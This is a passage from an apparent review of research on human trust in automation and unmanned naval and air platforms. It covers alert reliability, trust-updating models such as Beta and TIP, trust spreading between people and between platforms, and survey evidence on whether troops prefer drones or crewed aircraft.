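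The low figure for human factors is weak evidence that they have little effect on trust. Its margin of error included zero, as did the one for the environment, and Hancock and colleagues warned that both figures could change as more studies appeared. A factor also has to vary for a correlation to appear, so an experiment on only 20-year-old students can't show how age affects trust.

Later work partly revised the picture. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*, by Schaefer, Billings and colleagues, compared the findings on robots with research on automation in general. In a 2016 analysis summarised by Wilson and colleagues, Schaefer and three co-authors found that a system's capabilities and behaviour again mattered more than users' demographics or thinking skills. But users' feelings about the system, such as their confidence in it and attitude towards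 it, mattered about as much as its capabilities. This finding is somewhat circular, because confidence in a machine is close to trust in it.

*A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* examined what the truster stands to lose, which researchers often overlook although it is part of most definitions of trust. Participants in laboratory studies tend to have little at stake. In one drone experiment that researchers have used to model trust, they received $10 and could earn up to $5 more by doing well, whereas a commander could lose a ship. A commander also cannot learn from an average over such studies which factor matters in the strait. Sheridan argues that the answer depends entirely on context. For a nuclear reactor's automatic shutdown, for example, reliability is critical and almost nothing else matters.

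### Alerts and silence

Someone who uses a warning system can trust its alerts but not its silence, or the reverse. In the early 2000s the human-factors researcher Joachim Meyer separated compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, from reliance, which in his narrower sense is relaxing when it gives none. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust in Highly Automated AAM* (Yamani, 2025) uses the example of a smoke detector, where leaving the building when it sounds is compliance and staying inside while it is quiet is reliance.

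False alarms and misses ought to affect these decisions differently. The strait's detector misses 10% of hostile boats and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. The table shows what happens if either error rate rises to 50% while the other stays the same.

| Detector | Chance that a flagged boat is hostile | Chance that an unflagged boat is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 27% | 0.2% |
| Many false alarms | 3.5% | 0.4% |
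| Many misses | 17% | 1.1% |

Frequent false alarms make alerts unreliable but barely change the chance that an unflagged boat is hostile. Frequent misses make an unflagged boat five times as likely to be hostile, though an alert keeps much of its value. A commander who understood this would respond to frequent false alarms by checking alerts before acting on them, and to frequent misses by posting more lookouts.

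In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control* (2006), Dixon and Wickens had participants fly a simulated drone. A high rate of false alarms made them respond to alerts more slowly and less accurately, which researchers call the "cry wolf" effect. But false alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so it was unclear whether the kind of error mattered or only how visible it was.

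Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) made false alarms and misses equally noticeable in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors in a simulated drone collision avoidance task*. Their 68 participants monitored drones with software that warned of collisions. According to Yamani's account of the experiment, one version of the software was always right, while others were right 70% of the time and leaned towards either false alarms or misses. Both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts, and trust grew during the experiment only among people with the perfect version. As Meyer's distinction predicts, participants complied more with the miss-prone software than with the version prone to false alarms, but relied less on the miss-prone software's silence.

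Trust helped to explain why errors reduced compliance with alerts, but not why they reduced reliance on the system's silence. People may start checking a quiet system without trusting it less. The experiment's error rate of about 30% is a weakness, since Yamani himself calls such rates unrealistically high. Outside the laboratory, false alarms would also be easier to notice than misses. A false alarm in the strait ends with a boarding team apologising to fishermen, but a missed hostile boat that does nothing that night leaves no trace. The commander will therefore probably lose faith in the alerts well before doubting that silence means no threat.

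Trust also depends on how foolish an error looks. Poornima Madhavan and colleagues found that people lost trust in an aid that made mistakes on easy targets, even when it was perfect on hard ones. But what humans find easy is a poor guide to how reliable software is, because software may fail on a boat that any sailor would recognise and still outperform the sailor at a distance.

People can also trust cues too much and too little at the same time. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty personnel whose training included looking for threats in seabed sonar images, which unmanned vehicles collect. Software circled possible targets, and the participants accepted or rejected each circle. While rested, they accepted 26.8% of the wrong cues and rejected 21.7% of the correct ones.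 They found 79.4% of the targets with the cues and 78.7% without them, so the software didn't measurably help.

Telling these people to trust the software less might have cut the 26.8%, but it would probably have raised the 21.7%. They needed better resolution, so that they trusted the correct cues more and the wrong ones less. A bare circle does little to help with that, because it doesn't show why the software drew it or how strong the match was.

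### When an alert justifies a response

Even a commander whose trust is perfectly calibrated still has to decide what to do about a boat that is 27% likely to be hostile. That depends on the costs of being wrong. Let p be the probability that the boat is hostile. If the commander does nothing, the expected cost is p times the cost of missing a threat. If the commander responds, it is (1 − p) times the cost of a needless response. Responding is better when

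p × (cost of missing a threat) > (1 − p) × (cost of a needless response)

For a response to be worthwhile, a miss must therefore be more than (1 − p)/p times as bad as a needless response. When p is 27%, this ratio is 0.73/0.27, or about 2.7. At dusk, when an alert means only a 3.5% chance, it is about 27. For an unflagged boat, at 0.2%, it is over 450.

Each of the commander's possible responses has its own threshold. Suppose that missing an attack is a loss of 100 units, sending a camera to a harmless boat is a loss of 1, boarding it is a loss of 10 and firing on it is a loss of 100. Sending the camera is justified if p is above about 1%, boarding above about 9% and firing above 50%. At 27%, the commander should send the camera or the boarding team but hold fire. At 3.5%, only the camera is justified. The camera may also resolve the uncertainty by showing nets or explosives, which is a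 reason to use it first if there is time.

Responses do not always work. If a boarding team stops only half of the attacks it tries to stop, boarding prevents only half the expected harm from a miss. At a 27% chance of attack, boarding is then justified only if a miss would do about 5.4 times as much harm as a needless boarding. Boarding a boat full of explosives could also kill the team, which raises the required ratio further. Nobody can measure these harms exactly, but the rule still shows why it is a mistake to fire just because the software is usually right, or to ignore an alert just because it is probably false.

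Miscalibrated trust leads to bad decisions by giving the commander the wrong value of p. A commander who wrongly believes that 60% of the vessel's alerts are correct would accept any response for which a miss is more than 0.67 times as bad as a needless response. With the figures above, that includes opening fire, even though the commander's values and decision rule have not changed.

### Learning from direct experience

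People who work with a machine revise this estimate as they see it succeed and fail. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe the process with a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The average of the curve is the predicted level of trust:

trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. These amounts, called gains, differ from person to person. For most people in the data, the failure gain was larger, which agrees with earlier findings that a bad experience changes trust more than a good one.

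Suppose an operator ashore starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so trust is 6/10, or 0.60. The gain is 1 for a success and 2 for a failure. If the vessel gets 9 of 10 detections right in a session, α rises by 9 to 15 and β rises by 2 to 6, so trust rises to 15/21, or about 0.71. If it gets only 5 of 10 right, α rises to 11 and β to 14, so trust falls to 11/25, or 0.44. From the same starting values, a single failure lowers trust from 0.60 to 0.50, and it takes three successes in a row to restore it.

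Trust also changes more slowly as operators gain experience. A veteran with α = 60 and β = 40 has the same trust of 0.60, but one failure lowers it only to 0.59. This is sensible while the vessel stays the same. If a software update suddenly reduces its performance to 5 correct detections in 10, the newcomer's trust will fall below 0.50 within one session. The veteran's will take 40 detections to fall to 0.50, because it is still partly based on the vessel's performance before the update.

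If the machine's reliability stays constant at r, trust eventually settles at

r × (gain for success) / [r × (gain for success) + (1 − r) × (gain for failure)]

With a gain of 1 for successes and 2 for failures, trust in a vessel that is right 90% of the time settles at about 0.82, and trust in one that is right half the time settles at about 0.33. If trust is read as an estimate of reliability, both figures are too low, and more experience will not correct them. Trust settles at r only when the two gains are equal. The decision rule already accounts for the consequences of failure, which can be severe, so a commander who also gives failures double weight when estimating reliability counts those consequences twice.

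Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with four simulated surveillance drones and rated their trust after every trial. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Participants fell into three types: "Bayesian decision makers" revised their trust much as the model predicts, "oscillators" swung up and down, and "disbelievers" kept their trust low. A forecast for the average person may therefore be wrong for a particular officer on watch. The model also makes two simplifications that are doubtful for people at war. It ignores the order of successes and failures, and it counts a missed attack and a mislabelled dinghy as equal failures.

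### How researchers measure trust

Guo and Yang could fit their model because participants reported their trust a hundred times, but most researchers ask only once, at the end. A common questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation from 2000, has twelve statements about trust and distrust, which people rate from 1 to 7. Questionnaires measure people's attitude directly, but they interrupt the work, and researchers cannot tell from a single final score whether trust was rising or falling.

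Researchers can also observe behaviour without interrupting the task, recording how often people follow a prompt, override the machine or hand it a task, and how quickly they respond. Behaviour is only indirect evidence of trust, because a commander who boards a boat after an alert may trust the alert or may think a needless boarding would do little harm. Physiological measures such as brain activity, skin conductance and eye movements are continuous, but the sensors can be intrusive and their signals noisy. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) left them out of its analysis of trust because the suitable ones measure arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

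Their study of 17 US Army aviators shows that the other two kinds of measure can diverge. The aviators handled four simulated flying tasks at once and could switch on automation for any of them. Those who generally trusted technology more also gave the automation higher trust ratings, but neither score predicted how much they used it. Whether the automation was 70% or 90% reliable didn't affect their use either. They followed prompts to switch it on more often when their workload was high, and handed over tracking and resource management more readily than communications. A study of 17 people in five-minute trials is too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use, but people may accept help from automation when they are busy even if they don't trust it much.

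Different measures of trust can also give different results. In the simulator experiment by Wilson and colleagues, scores on two trust questionnaires did not differ between operators with the 90% and the 70% accurate software. However, operators with the better version agreed more with a single statement, that when uncertain they would believe the system over themselves. That item comes closest to the decision an operator faces, whereas a total score combines it with questions about familiarity or suspicion. A reanalysis of earlier experiments found that the Checklist and a newer scale built on performance, process and purpose were only weakly related, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things.

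Smith and colleagues kept the sonar searchers awake for over 24 hours and then had them repeat the search. The searchers trusted the cues less, although the software behaved exactly as before. The rates at which they accepted wrong cues and rejected correct ones did not clearly change. Fatigue may not fully explain the lower trust, because the searchers had also seen more of the software's errors by then.

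More important for commanders, the searchers' confidence had become a worse guide to which detections were real by the second morning. The searchers rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5, and in real operations such ratings help determine what a navy sends to investigate. Average confidence in wrong detections had risen from 2.1 to 2.5, while confidence in correct ones had hardly changed. The searchers still found about as many targets. A commander who received only the ratings could not have known that they had become less reliable.

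### When outcomes never reach the commander

Guo and Yang state that the Beta model applies when a person works with a machine repeatedly and can observe how well it does. An operator ashore meets both conditions, but the commander usually meets neither. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) examines a situation closer to the commander's. In the study, 51 people supervised simulated robots searching for survivors, and the model allows for a system that sends updates only when something has noticeably changed. But those supervisors had the search on a screen and learned their score after each session.

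The frigate's commander also knows the outcomes of too few alerts to judge a vessel's reliability. Over ten detections, a vessel that is right 70% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of doing at least as well as one that is right 90% of the time. Over three detections, the chance is almost one in two, so three known outcomes give the commander almost no basis for telling a good vessel from a mediocre one.

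The outcomes that reach the commander are also a biased sample. Suppose the vessel makes 100 detections in a month and gets 90 right. An operator who sees them all, starting from α = 6 and β = 4 with the same gains as before, ends with trust of 96/120, or 0.80. The commander starts from the same point but hears about five of the ten failures, because failures cause trouble, and only three of the 90 successes. The commander's trust falls to 9/23, or 0.39.

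Silence biases the commander the other way, toward too much trust. If the commander counts thirty quiet nights as thirty successes, trust in the vessel's silence rises from 0.60 to 36/40, or 0.90. Hostile boats may have passed on several of those nights, but nobody will count those nights as failures unless the boats attack or someone else spots them.

A commander usually finds out whether a platform's alert was right only by acting on it, for example by boarding the flagged boat. A commander who has lost faith in the alerts will stop boarding flagged boats, and so will not see whether a software update has since fixed the fault. The operator might notice the fix within a week, so the commander's best chance of learning about it is to ask the operator.

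## How trust spreads between people and between platforms

The operator ashore has seen far more of the vessels' successes and failures than the commander, so the commander asks for the operator's opinion of the vessels and has to decide how much weight to give it. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) model this step mathematically in *Enabling Team of Teams*. Their Trust Inference and Propagation (TIP) model covers both direct experience, which comes from working with a robot, and indirect experience, which comes through another person.

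### How a colleague's opinion changes trust

TIP keeps the two running totals of the Beta model, α for good experience and β for bad, and trust is still α / (α + β). When a colleague states how much they trust a platform, the listener compares that figure with their own trust. A higher figure adds to α and a lower one adds to β:

new α = old α + ŝ × w × (u − t), if u is higher than t

new β = old β + f̂ × w × (t − u), if u is lower than t

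In these equations, t is the listener's trust in the platform before hearing the report, u is the trust the colleague reports, and w is the listener's trust in the colleague. All three run from 0 to 1. The indirect gains, ŝ for favourable reports and f̂ for unfavourable ones, measure how strongly this listener responds to other people's opinions.

Suppose the commander starts with α = 6 and β = 4, so trust in the middle vessel is 0.60. The commander trusts the operator at 0.8, and both indirect gains are 5. If the operator reports trust of 0.9 in the vessel, the gap is 0.3 and α rises by 5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 1.2. The commander's trust becomes 7.2/11.2, about 0.64. If the operator reports 0.3, β rises by 1.2 and trust falls to 6/11.2, about 0.54. If the commander trusted the operator at only 0.4, either report would add 0.6 rather than 1.2, and the report of 0.9 would raise trust to about 0.62.

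These changes are small. If a success that the commander sees in person adds 1 to α, the operator's 0.9 counts for little more than one such success, even if the operator has watched the vessel label boats for a month. A listener with higher indirect gains would respond more, but in these equations the response does not depend on how much the operator has seen.

The model also treats agreement and repetition oddly. If the operator reports 0.60, the same as the commander's own figure, neither total changes. But if the operator arrived at that figure by watching 500 detections, the report ought to make the commander surer of it, and so slower to abandon it after one failure. Repetition shouldn't raise trust by itself, yet if the operator reports 0.9 on ten successive watches without having seen anything new, the commander's trust climbs to 0.77. This effect of repetition may well be accurate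 as a description of people, since a familiar claim is easy to mistake for a well-supported one, but it would be a poor guide to how much to trust a vessel.

Guo and colleagues prove that a person who only hears reports about a robot will eventually trust it exactly as much as the colleague who works with it, as long as the robot's reliability and the listener's trust in the colleague stay constant. A commander who relies on an operator's reports will therefore end up misjudging the platform in the same way the operator does. For example, if the operator gives failures twice the weight of successes, both will settle at a trust of about 0.82 in a vessel that is right 90% of the time, and further conversations between them will not correct the error.

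### The test with fifteen pairs

Guo and colleagues tested TIP on 15 pairs of people. Each pair searched for threats with two simulated drones, one set to be right 90% of the time and the other 60%. In each of 15 sessions, the computer randomly assigned each partner one of the drones. The partners worked separately through ten locations with four camera views at each. They had three seconds to click "Danger" or "Clear", while the drone highlighted any view in which it detected a threat.

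After each session, participants rated their trust in the drone they had just used. They then saw their partner's rating of the other drone, but not how many locations it had got right, and updated their own rating of that drone. Finally, they rated how much they trusted their partner's judgement of drones.

Average trust in the better drone rose from 0.57 to 0.83, while average trust in the worse one fell from 0.61 to 0.46. The researchers then fitted TIP to each person's ratings and compared it with two simpler models, one that ignored the partner's reports and one that ignored the participant's own experience. The table gives each model's typical error on the scale from 0 to 1.

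| Model | Drone right 90% of the time | Drone right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and indirect experience (TIP) | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Direct experience only | 0.085 | 0.107 |
| Indirect experience only | 0.128 | 0.130 |

Adding the partner's reports to the model cut its error by about a third for the better drone and a quarter for the worse one. The model without reports did much better than the model without direct experience, which indicates that people relied mainly on what they saw for themselves.

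The comparison gives TIP some advantage. TIP fits six parameters to each person's 16 ratings of a drone, two more than the model with direct experience only, and extra parameters make a close fit easier. Forecasting is a fairer test. Using only the earlier ratings, TIP predicted the last seven with typical errors of 0.052 and 0.077, which suggests that it had captured a real pattern, but the researchers gave no matching forecast for the simpler models. The procedure also encouraged participants to take their partner's rating into account. They saw it on the screen and were asked to update their own in light of it, which is a stronger prompt than a remark over the radio.

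The most useful result for a commander is that each pair reached its own consensus about the worse drone, even though the drone's accuracy was the same for everybody. At the start, partners' ratings of a drone differed by 0.27 on average, about as much as those of people in different pairs. By the end, partners' ratings of the worse drone differed by only 0.07, while those of people in different pairs still differed by 0.22. When an operator and a watch officer agree about a vessel, their agreement may therefore come from talking to each other rather than from the vessel's performance.

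### From two equals to a chain of command

TIP assumes that colleagues report their trust honestly. Participants in the experiment had a reason to do so, because each received $15 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on the pair's combined accuracy. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that trust is less likely to converge quickly if someone has a motive to cheat. An operator who admits that a vessel is unreliable may lose it or annoy the officer who asked for it. Ukrainian commanders have described systematic false reporting between ranks. Even a mild overstatement can hide a problem completely. If the operator's trust has fallen to 0.3 but the operator tells the commander 0.6, the commander's trust does not change.

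The model also has people express trust as one number. Guo and colleagues argue that this is practical, because tracking several numbers is a burden and one was enough to follow how trust changed in their data. But one number can't convey a warning like the watch officer's about dusk. If an operator averages a vessel's daylight and dusk performance into a single figure, the commander can't see the difference between them.

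The participants held no rank over one another. In TIP, rank could affect w, the listener's trust in the colleague, and some evidence suggests it would. Milanovich, Driskell and colleagues (1998), in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, gave inexperienced pilots identical descriptions of two crew members, and the pilots still expected the captain to be more skilled. If the same holds aboard ship, juniors will give a senior's opinion of a vessel more weight than the senior gives theirs, even when only the juniors have worked with it.

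For example, suppose a new operator trusts the vessel at 0.3 (α = 3, β = 7) and the commander at 0.95, while the commander trusts the vessel at 0.6 and the operator at 0.4. All the indirect gains are 5. After they exchange views, the operator's trust in the vessel rises to 0.39 and the commander's falls to 0.57. The operator, who has used the vessel, changes their view more than the commander, who hasn't. A veteran whose trust is also 0.3 but is based on ten times as much experience would barely change their view, which is a reason to send the commander's questions to the operator who has spent the longest with the vessels.

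A chain of command usually has more than two people, and TIP suggests that a warning can weaken as it passes along. If a supervisor sits between the operator and the commander, and the supervisor and commander both start at 0.60 with the original settings, an operator's report of 0.3 lowers the supervisor's trust to 0.54. The commander's trust then falls only to 0.58 if the supervisor reports 0.54 as their own view, but to 0.54 if the supervisor repeats the operator's figure and says whose it was. Guo and colleagues tested only pairs, so this example extends their equations beyond their evidence, but the effect requires only that each person moves part of the way towards what they hear.

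Commanders may also be slow to lose trust in a messenger who makes mistakes. In Chung and Yang's *"Should I Rely on You or the AI?"* (2026), which Purdue University summarises, leaders worked with team members who differed in ability and integrity. Leaders' trust in humans stayed stable, but their trust in AI agents fell when either quality was low, and low integrity mattered more than low ability. A commander who behaves like these leaders could keep giving full weight to an operator who judges vessels badly. The result also fits poorly with TIP's assumption that trust in a robot depends mainly on its performance. A vessel that labels boats well but strays from its assigned station could lose a commander's trust, and a count of correct labels would not explain why.

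### What later trials add

TIP first appeared in *TIP* (January 2023), a conference paper that Guo and colleagues last revised in July 2024. Another published version with the same title also reports a test with 15 pairs.

*Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) reports a larger trial with 64 people, which compared pairs of friends with pairs of strangers over 15 sessions with two drones. Trust spread in both groups, and friends trusted each other much more than strangers did. TIP multiplies every report by trust in the person giving it, so friends should have influenced each other more, but the trial found no significant difference in influence.

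This doesn't refute the multiplication, because the predicted difference is small. If a friend's w is 0.9 and a stranger's is 0.6, a report of 0.9 moves the commander in the earlier example to 0.65 if it comes from a friend and 0.63 if it comes from a stranger. A study of thirty-two pairs could easily miss a gap of about 0.015. Alternatively, people may like and trust a friend in general without thinking them a good judge of drones. The second explanation would be more encouraging for the commander, because it means that friendship with an operator need not distort the commander's beliefs about a vessel.

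*Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* (Renata and Lee, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the proof that colleagues end up with equal trust. It simulates teams whose members talk, take turns with a machine and learn from their own experience of it. Their trust did not settle at similar levels, and small early events could change where each person's trust ended up. Renata and Lee report that the lack of convergence fits data from human participants. They add that studies which find convergence typically last only hours or days, whereas they are concerned with missions as long as a journey into deep space.

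A naval deployment falls between the two. One watch officer might see two false alarms on the first night, stop consulting the vessels and miss the month of good performance that follows, while a colleague on the next watch comes to depend on them. Under TIP, their levels of trust would converge only if they kept comparing notes. Renata and Lee suggest structured debriefs or a shared display of how the automation has performed, which would give both officers the same evidence instead of each other's conclusions.

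*Investigating the Impact of Trust in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (Obi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) averages a team's trust to decide which robot should get which task. In simulated teams of up to ten humans and ten robots, allowing for trust generally helped more when the team was larger. But an average of 0.6 could mean that everybody has mild doubts, or that half the team trusts a vessel at 0.9 and the other half at 0.3. The average also gives equal weight to an operator who has used the vessel for a year and a commander who never has. In the paper's model, trust fades when people have no contact with a robot. TIP leaves this out, and it would matter to a commander who hears about a vessel once a month.

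There is little evidence on how trust develops in groups larger than two. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) presented a model of how trust develops between two agents and noted that the model did not cover groups of three or more, or the spread of distrust through reputation. *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) later reported interviews with 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. Interviews can show how people think a colleague's distrust affected them, but they cannot measure how much it changed their trust.

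### One unreliable platform among several

Trust can also spread from one machine to another. Suppose the northern vessel mislabels ten boats in an evening. The commander may lower their trust in that vessel alone, which researchers call component-specific trust, or treat all three as one system and trust them all less, which is system-wide trust. When one unreliable unit lowers trust in reliable ones, researchers call this a "pull-down effect" or contagion.

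The idea comes from laboratory work published in 2010 by Keller and Rice, who measured people's trust in several automated aids that differed in reliability. According to *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*, by Mator and Piper, errors by the unreliable aids lowered trust in the reliable ones. Operators with component-specific trust would have judged each aid by its own reliability. Mator and Piper note that this line of research had relied on undergraduates, who had no professional experience of telling reliable instruments from unreliable ones.

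*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports a related effect from an online study of robot swarms, in which each robot adjusts its movements to those of its nearest neighbours. The more the robots degraded, the less willing people were to rely on the swarm, even after the researchers controlled for how well it had found its targets. People also judged the degraded swarms worse at finding targets and exploring terrain. They were apparently reacting to visible damage as well as to results.

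It makes sense to trust one machine less because another failed only if the same cause could affect both. Trusting a whole swarm less after it loses several robots can also be reasonable, because the swarm may still find its current targets but be less likely to find later ones.

Suppose the commander thinks the northern vessel's ten errors are equally likely to come from salt on its own lens or from a software update that all three vessels received. The middle vessel is right 90% of the time if the fault is the lens and 60% if it is the software. The best estimate of its accuracy is then halfway between, at 75%, so the commander is right to trust it less after the northern vessel's errors. If the operator cleans the lens and the errors stop, the commander should raise the estimate. In a laboratory, every loss of trust in a good aid counts as a bias because the experimenter sets each aid's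 reliability separately, but some of that loss is justified in a fleet with common software.

### Thirteen fighter pilots

In *Is the Pull-Down Effect Overstated?*, Joseph Lyons of the Air Force Research Laboratory and four colleagues looked for the effect among people who might one day fly alongside drones. Dolan (2024) describes the experiment and quotes Lyons in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots, some retired and some still flying, supervised four drones in each of six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. In four of the scenarios one drone made an error, and in the other two none did. The pilots watched for errors, reported anything unusual and chose one drone to strike a ground target.

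Mator (one of Lyons's co-authors) and Piper described the design in more detail while data collection was still under way. The faulty drone lagged behind in formation and then corrected itself. If a pilot did not report this within 20 seconds, an air battle manager pointed it out over the headset. After each scenario, the pilots said which drone, if any, had made an error and rated their intention to rely on the drones. The choice of drone for the strike served as a second, behavioural measure of trust.

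The faulty drone did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, but it did demand more mental effort. The researchers had also given some of the drones different names and capabilities, in case this helped pilots tell them apart, but it made no clear difference. Lyons suggested to Dolan that the scenarios may not have given the pilots enough reason to care about these differences.

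A study of 13 pilots is too small to rule out a moderate pull-down effect. Each pilot saw 12 reliable drones flying with a faulty one and eight in groups with no faulty drone, so the natural test compares each pilot's average trust in the two sets. Even if the two averages had been equal across the 13 pilots, in a simple paired comparison the 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects compatible with the data) would extend about 0.6 standard deviations in each direction. If the faulty drone had lowered trust by half a standard deviation, usually considered a medium effect, a study of this size would have detected it less than 40% of the time. Mator and Piper had planned for 16 pilots, which would have helped only a little. Lyons himself told Dolan that the sample was small and that other researchers need to repeat the study.

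An average near zero can also result from people reacting in opposite ways. Chung and Yang (2026), in an experiment summarised in Purdue University's *New Paper on Individual Trust Bias Published in Human Factors* (2026), looked at how people judged one agent alongside another. Some moved their trust in the two closer together, fewer moved it further apart, and some showed no bias. Among 13 pilots, a few who trusted every drone less after one had lagged could offset a few who thought the others looked better by comparison. A commander who works with one officer needs to know which way that officer tends to err, which can't be learned from a group average.

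The study also does not show that experience protected the pilots. It did not test novices in the same simulator, so the task could explain why its results differ from earlier ones. The error was mild and corrected itself. The pilots could see which drone had made it, had to name that drone afterwards, and were told about any error they missed. All of this makes it easier to judge each drone separately. The study is good evidence that the pull-down effect is not inevitable when people have this much information about each machine, but weak evidence about how they behave with less.

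### When the picture hides the source

The frigate's commander has much less information about which vessel reported what. On a fused picture, symbols from all three vessels can look alike, and one symbol may combine reports from two of them. When a symbol is wrong, the commander may not be able to tell which vessel caused the error. Even a commander who could judge each machine separately, as the pilots could, would then have to trust everything on the screen equally.

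Suppose two of the vessels are right 90% of the time, the northern one is right 60% of the time, and each contributes 100 symbols. Of the 300 symbols, 240 are correct, so a commander who learns from outcomes alone will eventually expect 80% of them to be right. That estimate is too low for two of the vessels and far too high for the northern one. Treating the vessels alike also wastes checking effort, because the northern vessel produces 40 of the 60 errors. Checking its 100 symbols against the video would expose two-thirds of the errors, compared with about a third from checking 100 symbols at random.

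The commander can infer some of this from the map, since a symbol near the northern entrance probably came from the northern vessel. That works only while the vessels stay in separate waters. Otherwise the commander needs provenance, the record of which sensor, software and people produced a report, and when.

Even with provenance, the commander would have little evidence about each vessel, because the few outcomes that reach the frigate are divided among three. With three known outcomes for each, the northern vessel has about a one-in-three chance of looking at least as good as either of the others. With ten for each, the chance falls to about 8%. The operators will have seen ten outcomes per vessel long before the commander has. If they report that "the vessels are unreliable tonight", they also lower the commander's trust in the two good ones. The commander can doubt only the northern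 vessel's symbols, and go on using the rest, if the operators name that vessel and the display marks which symbols came from it.

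## What commanders and troops say about relying on unmanned platforms

Laboratory experiments measure trust in simulated drones whose error rates the researchers chose. In surveys, soldiers and officers say which platforms they would rely on. Their answers matter even when they misjudge a platform, because a commander who doesn't want a platform may never deploy it. But people may act differently from their survey answers when they need help, so their answers are more informative alongside a record of which platforms they use.

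### The preference for a pilot overhead

The best-known survey is about air strikes close to friendly troops. In 2014 and early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider questioned about 450 US joint terminal attack controllers, who direct aircraft onto targets from the ground, and joint fires observers, who give the controllers information about those targets (*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, 2018). A ground commander who needs an air strike depends on the judgement of both groups.

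Respondents said whether they would prefer a crewed or an unmanned aircraft for strikes in a range of combat scenarios. When the enemy was near and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90% preferred a crewed aircraft (quoted in Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers*). When both the aircrew and the ground troops were in great danger, 63% preferred one (Askonas and Howard, 2018, *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*). In interviews, controllers also said they would rather have one crewed A-10 (an attack aircraft built to support ground troops) than ten flown remotely.

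In the A-10 question, the aircraft is the same and only the pilot's location and the number of aircraft differ, so the slow speed or small weapons of the drones then in service can't explain the answer. Macdonald and Schneider concluded that controllers wanted pilots with "skin in the game", who shared some of the danger.

Macdonald and Schneider define confidence as the belief that an unmanned aircraft can complete a mission effectively, and trust as the willingness to use it. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, which is closer to what Macdonald and Schneider call confidence. Lee and See treat willingness to use a machine as an intention that may follow from that attitude. For example, a controller might believe that a drone would hit the target but ask for a crewed aircraft because hearing it overhead steadies the troops. Macdonald and Schneider would say that this controller has confidence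 in the drone but does not trust it. Under Lee and See's definition, the controller may trust the drone and have another reason for not using it.

The survey couldn't establish how much confidence people need before they are willing to use an unmanned aircraft. Respondents also reported which aircraft they preferred, but someone can prefer a crewed aircraft and still be quite willing to use an unmanned one. The answers therefore don't fully support "Troops don't trust drones", the claim in the title of the 2017 *Foreign Affairs* article that first presented the results.

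### Experience and contact with remote crews

Macdonald and Schneider found no significant difference in preference between respondents who had controlled armed unmanned aircraft in combat and those who had not. If unfamiliarity caused the preference, controllers who had worked with drones should have felt it less. On average, 20% of the aircraft that respondents had directed were unmanned. Respondents above that average liked unmanned aircraft slightly more, but if experience had no effect, a difference at least this large would still occur by chance about 31% of the time (p = 0.308).

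Respondents rarely knew the people flying either kind of aircraft. They had met the crew face to face beforehand 12% of the time for crewed aircraft and 6% for unmanned ones, and had spoken by telephone 30% and 13% of the time, respectively. Among those with more than average contact with remote crews, the share who preferred unmanned aircraft was twice as high, as was the share with no preference. This result was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.1146).

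A doubling can fail to reach statistical significance when few people hold the preference. Suppose 5% of 350 controllers with little contact prefer unmanned aircraft, compared with 10% of 100 with more contact. Even if contact really doubles the preference, a survey of this size would miss the effect more than half the time. The result is therefore poor evidence that contact makes no difference, but also poor evidence that contact builds trust, because controllers who already liked drones may have made more effort to talk to drone crews.

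### The critics and the strike records

Askonas and Howard blamed unfamiliarity, arguing that most controllers had hardly worked with armed drones. Howard had directed both manned and unmanned aircraft in Iraq as a Marine. The Marine Corps had no armed drones of its own, so its controllers seldom trained with them. Askonas and Howard thought the A-10 question measured attachment to a proven aircraft, much as a cavalryman in 1913 might have chosen one horse over ten horseless carriages. But both options were A-10s, so attachment to the aircraft can't be the whole explanation. Unfamiliarity remains plausible, since nobody had worked with a remotely piloted A-10.

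Askonas and Howard also argued that the controllers' fears were misplaced. Remote pilots can ignore danger to their aircraft, so they have less reason to stay away from a dangerous fight. Askonas and Howard counted only one documented case in Iraq and Afghanistan of an unmanned aircraft hitting US troops, against dozens for crewed aircraft. They admitted the comparison was inexact because there were more crewed aircraft. Comparing the risks would require the number of strikes each kind made near friendly troops.

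Macdonald and Schneider replied that they had set out to explain the controllers' perceptions, not to test whether they were correct. They denied recommending that pilots risk their lives to reassure troops. They acknowledged that the survey captured views at only one point in time and that they had used a snowball sample, in which participants refer researchers to other participants. Possible remedies included more joint training, basing remote pilots closer to the fighting and letting controllers fly the drones themselves.

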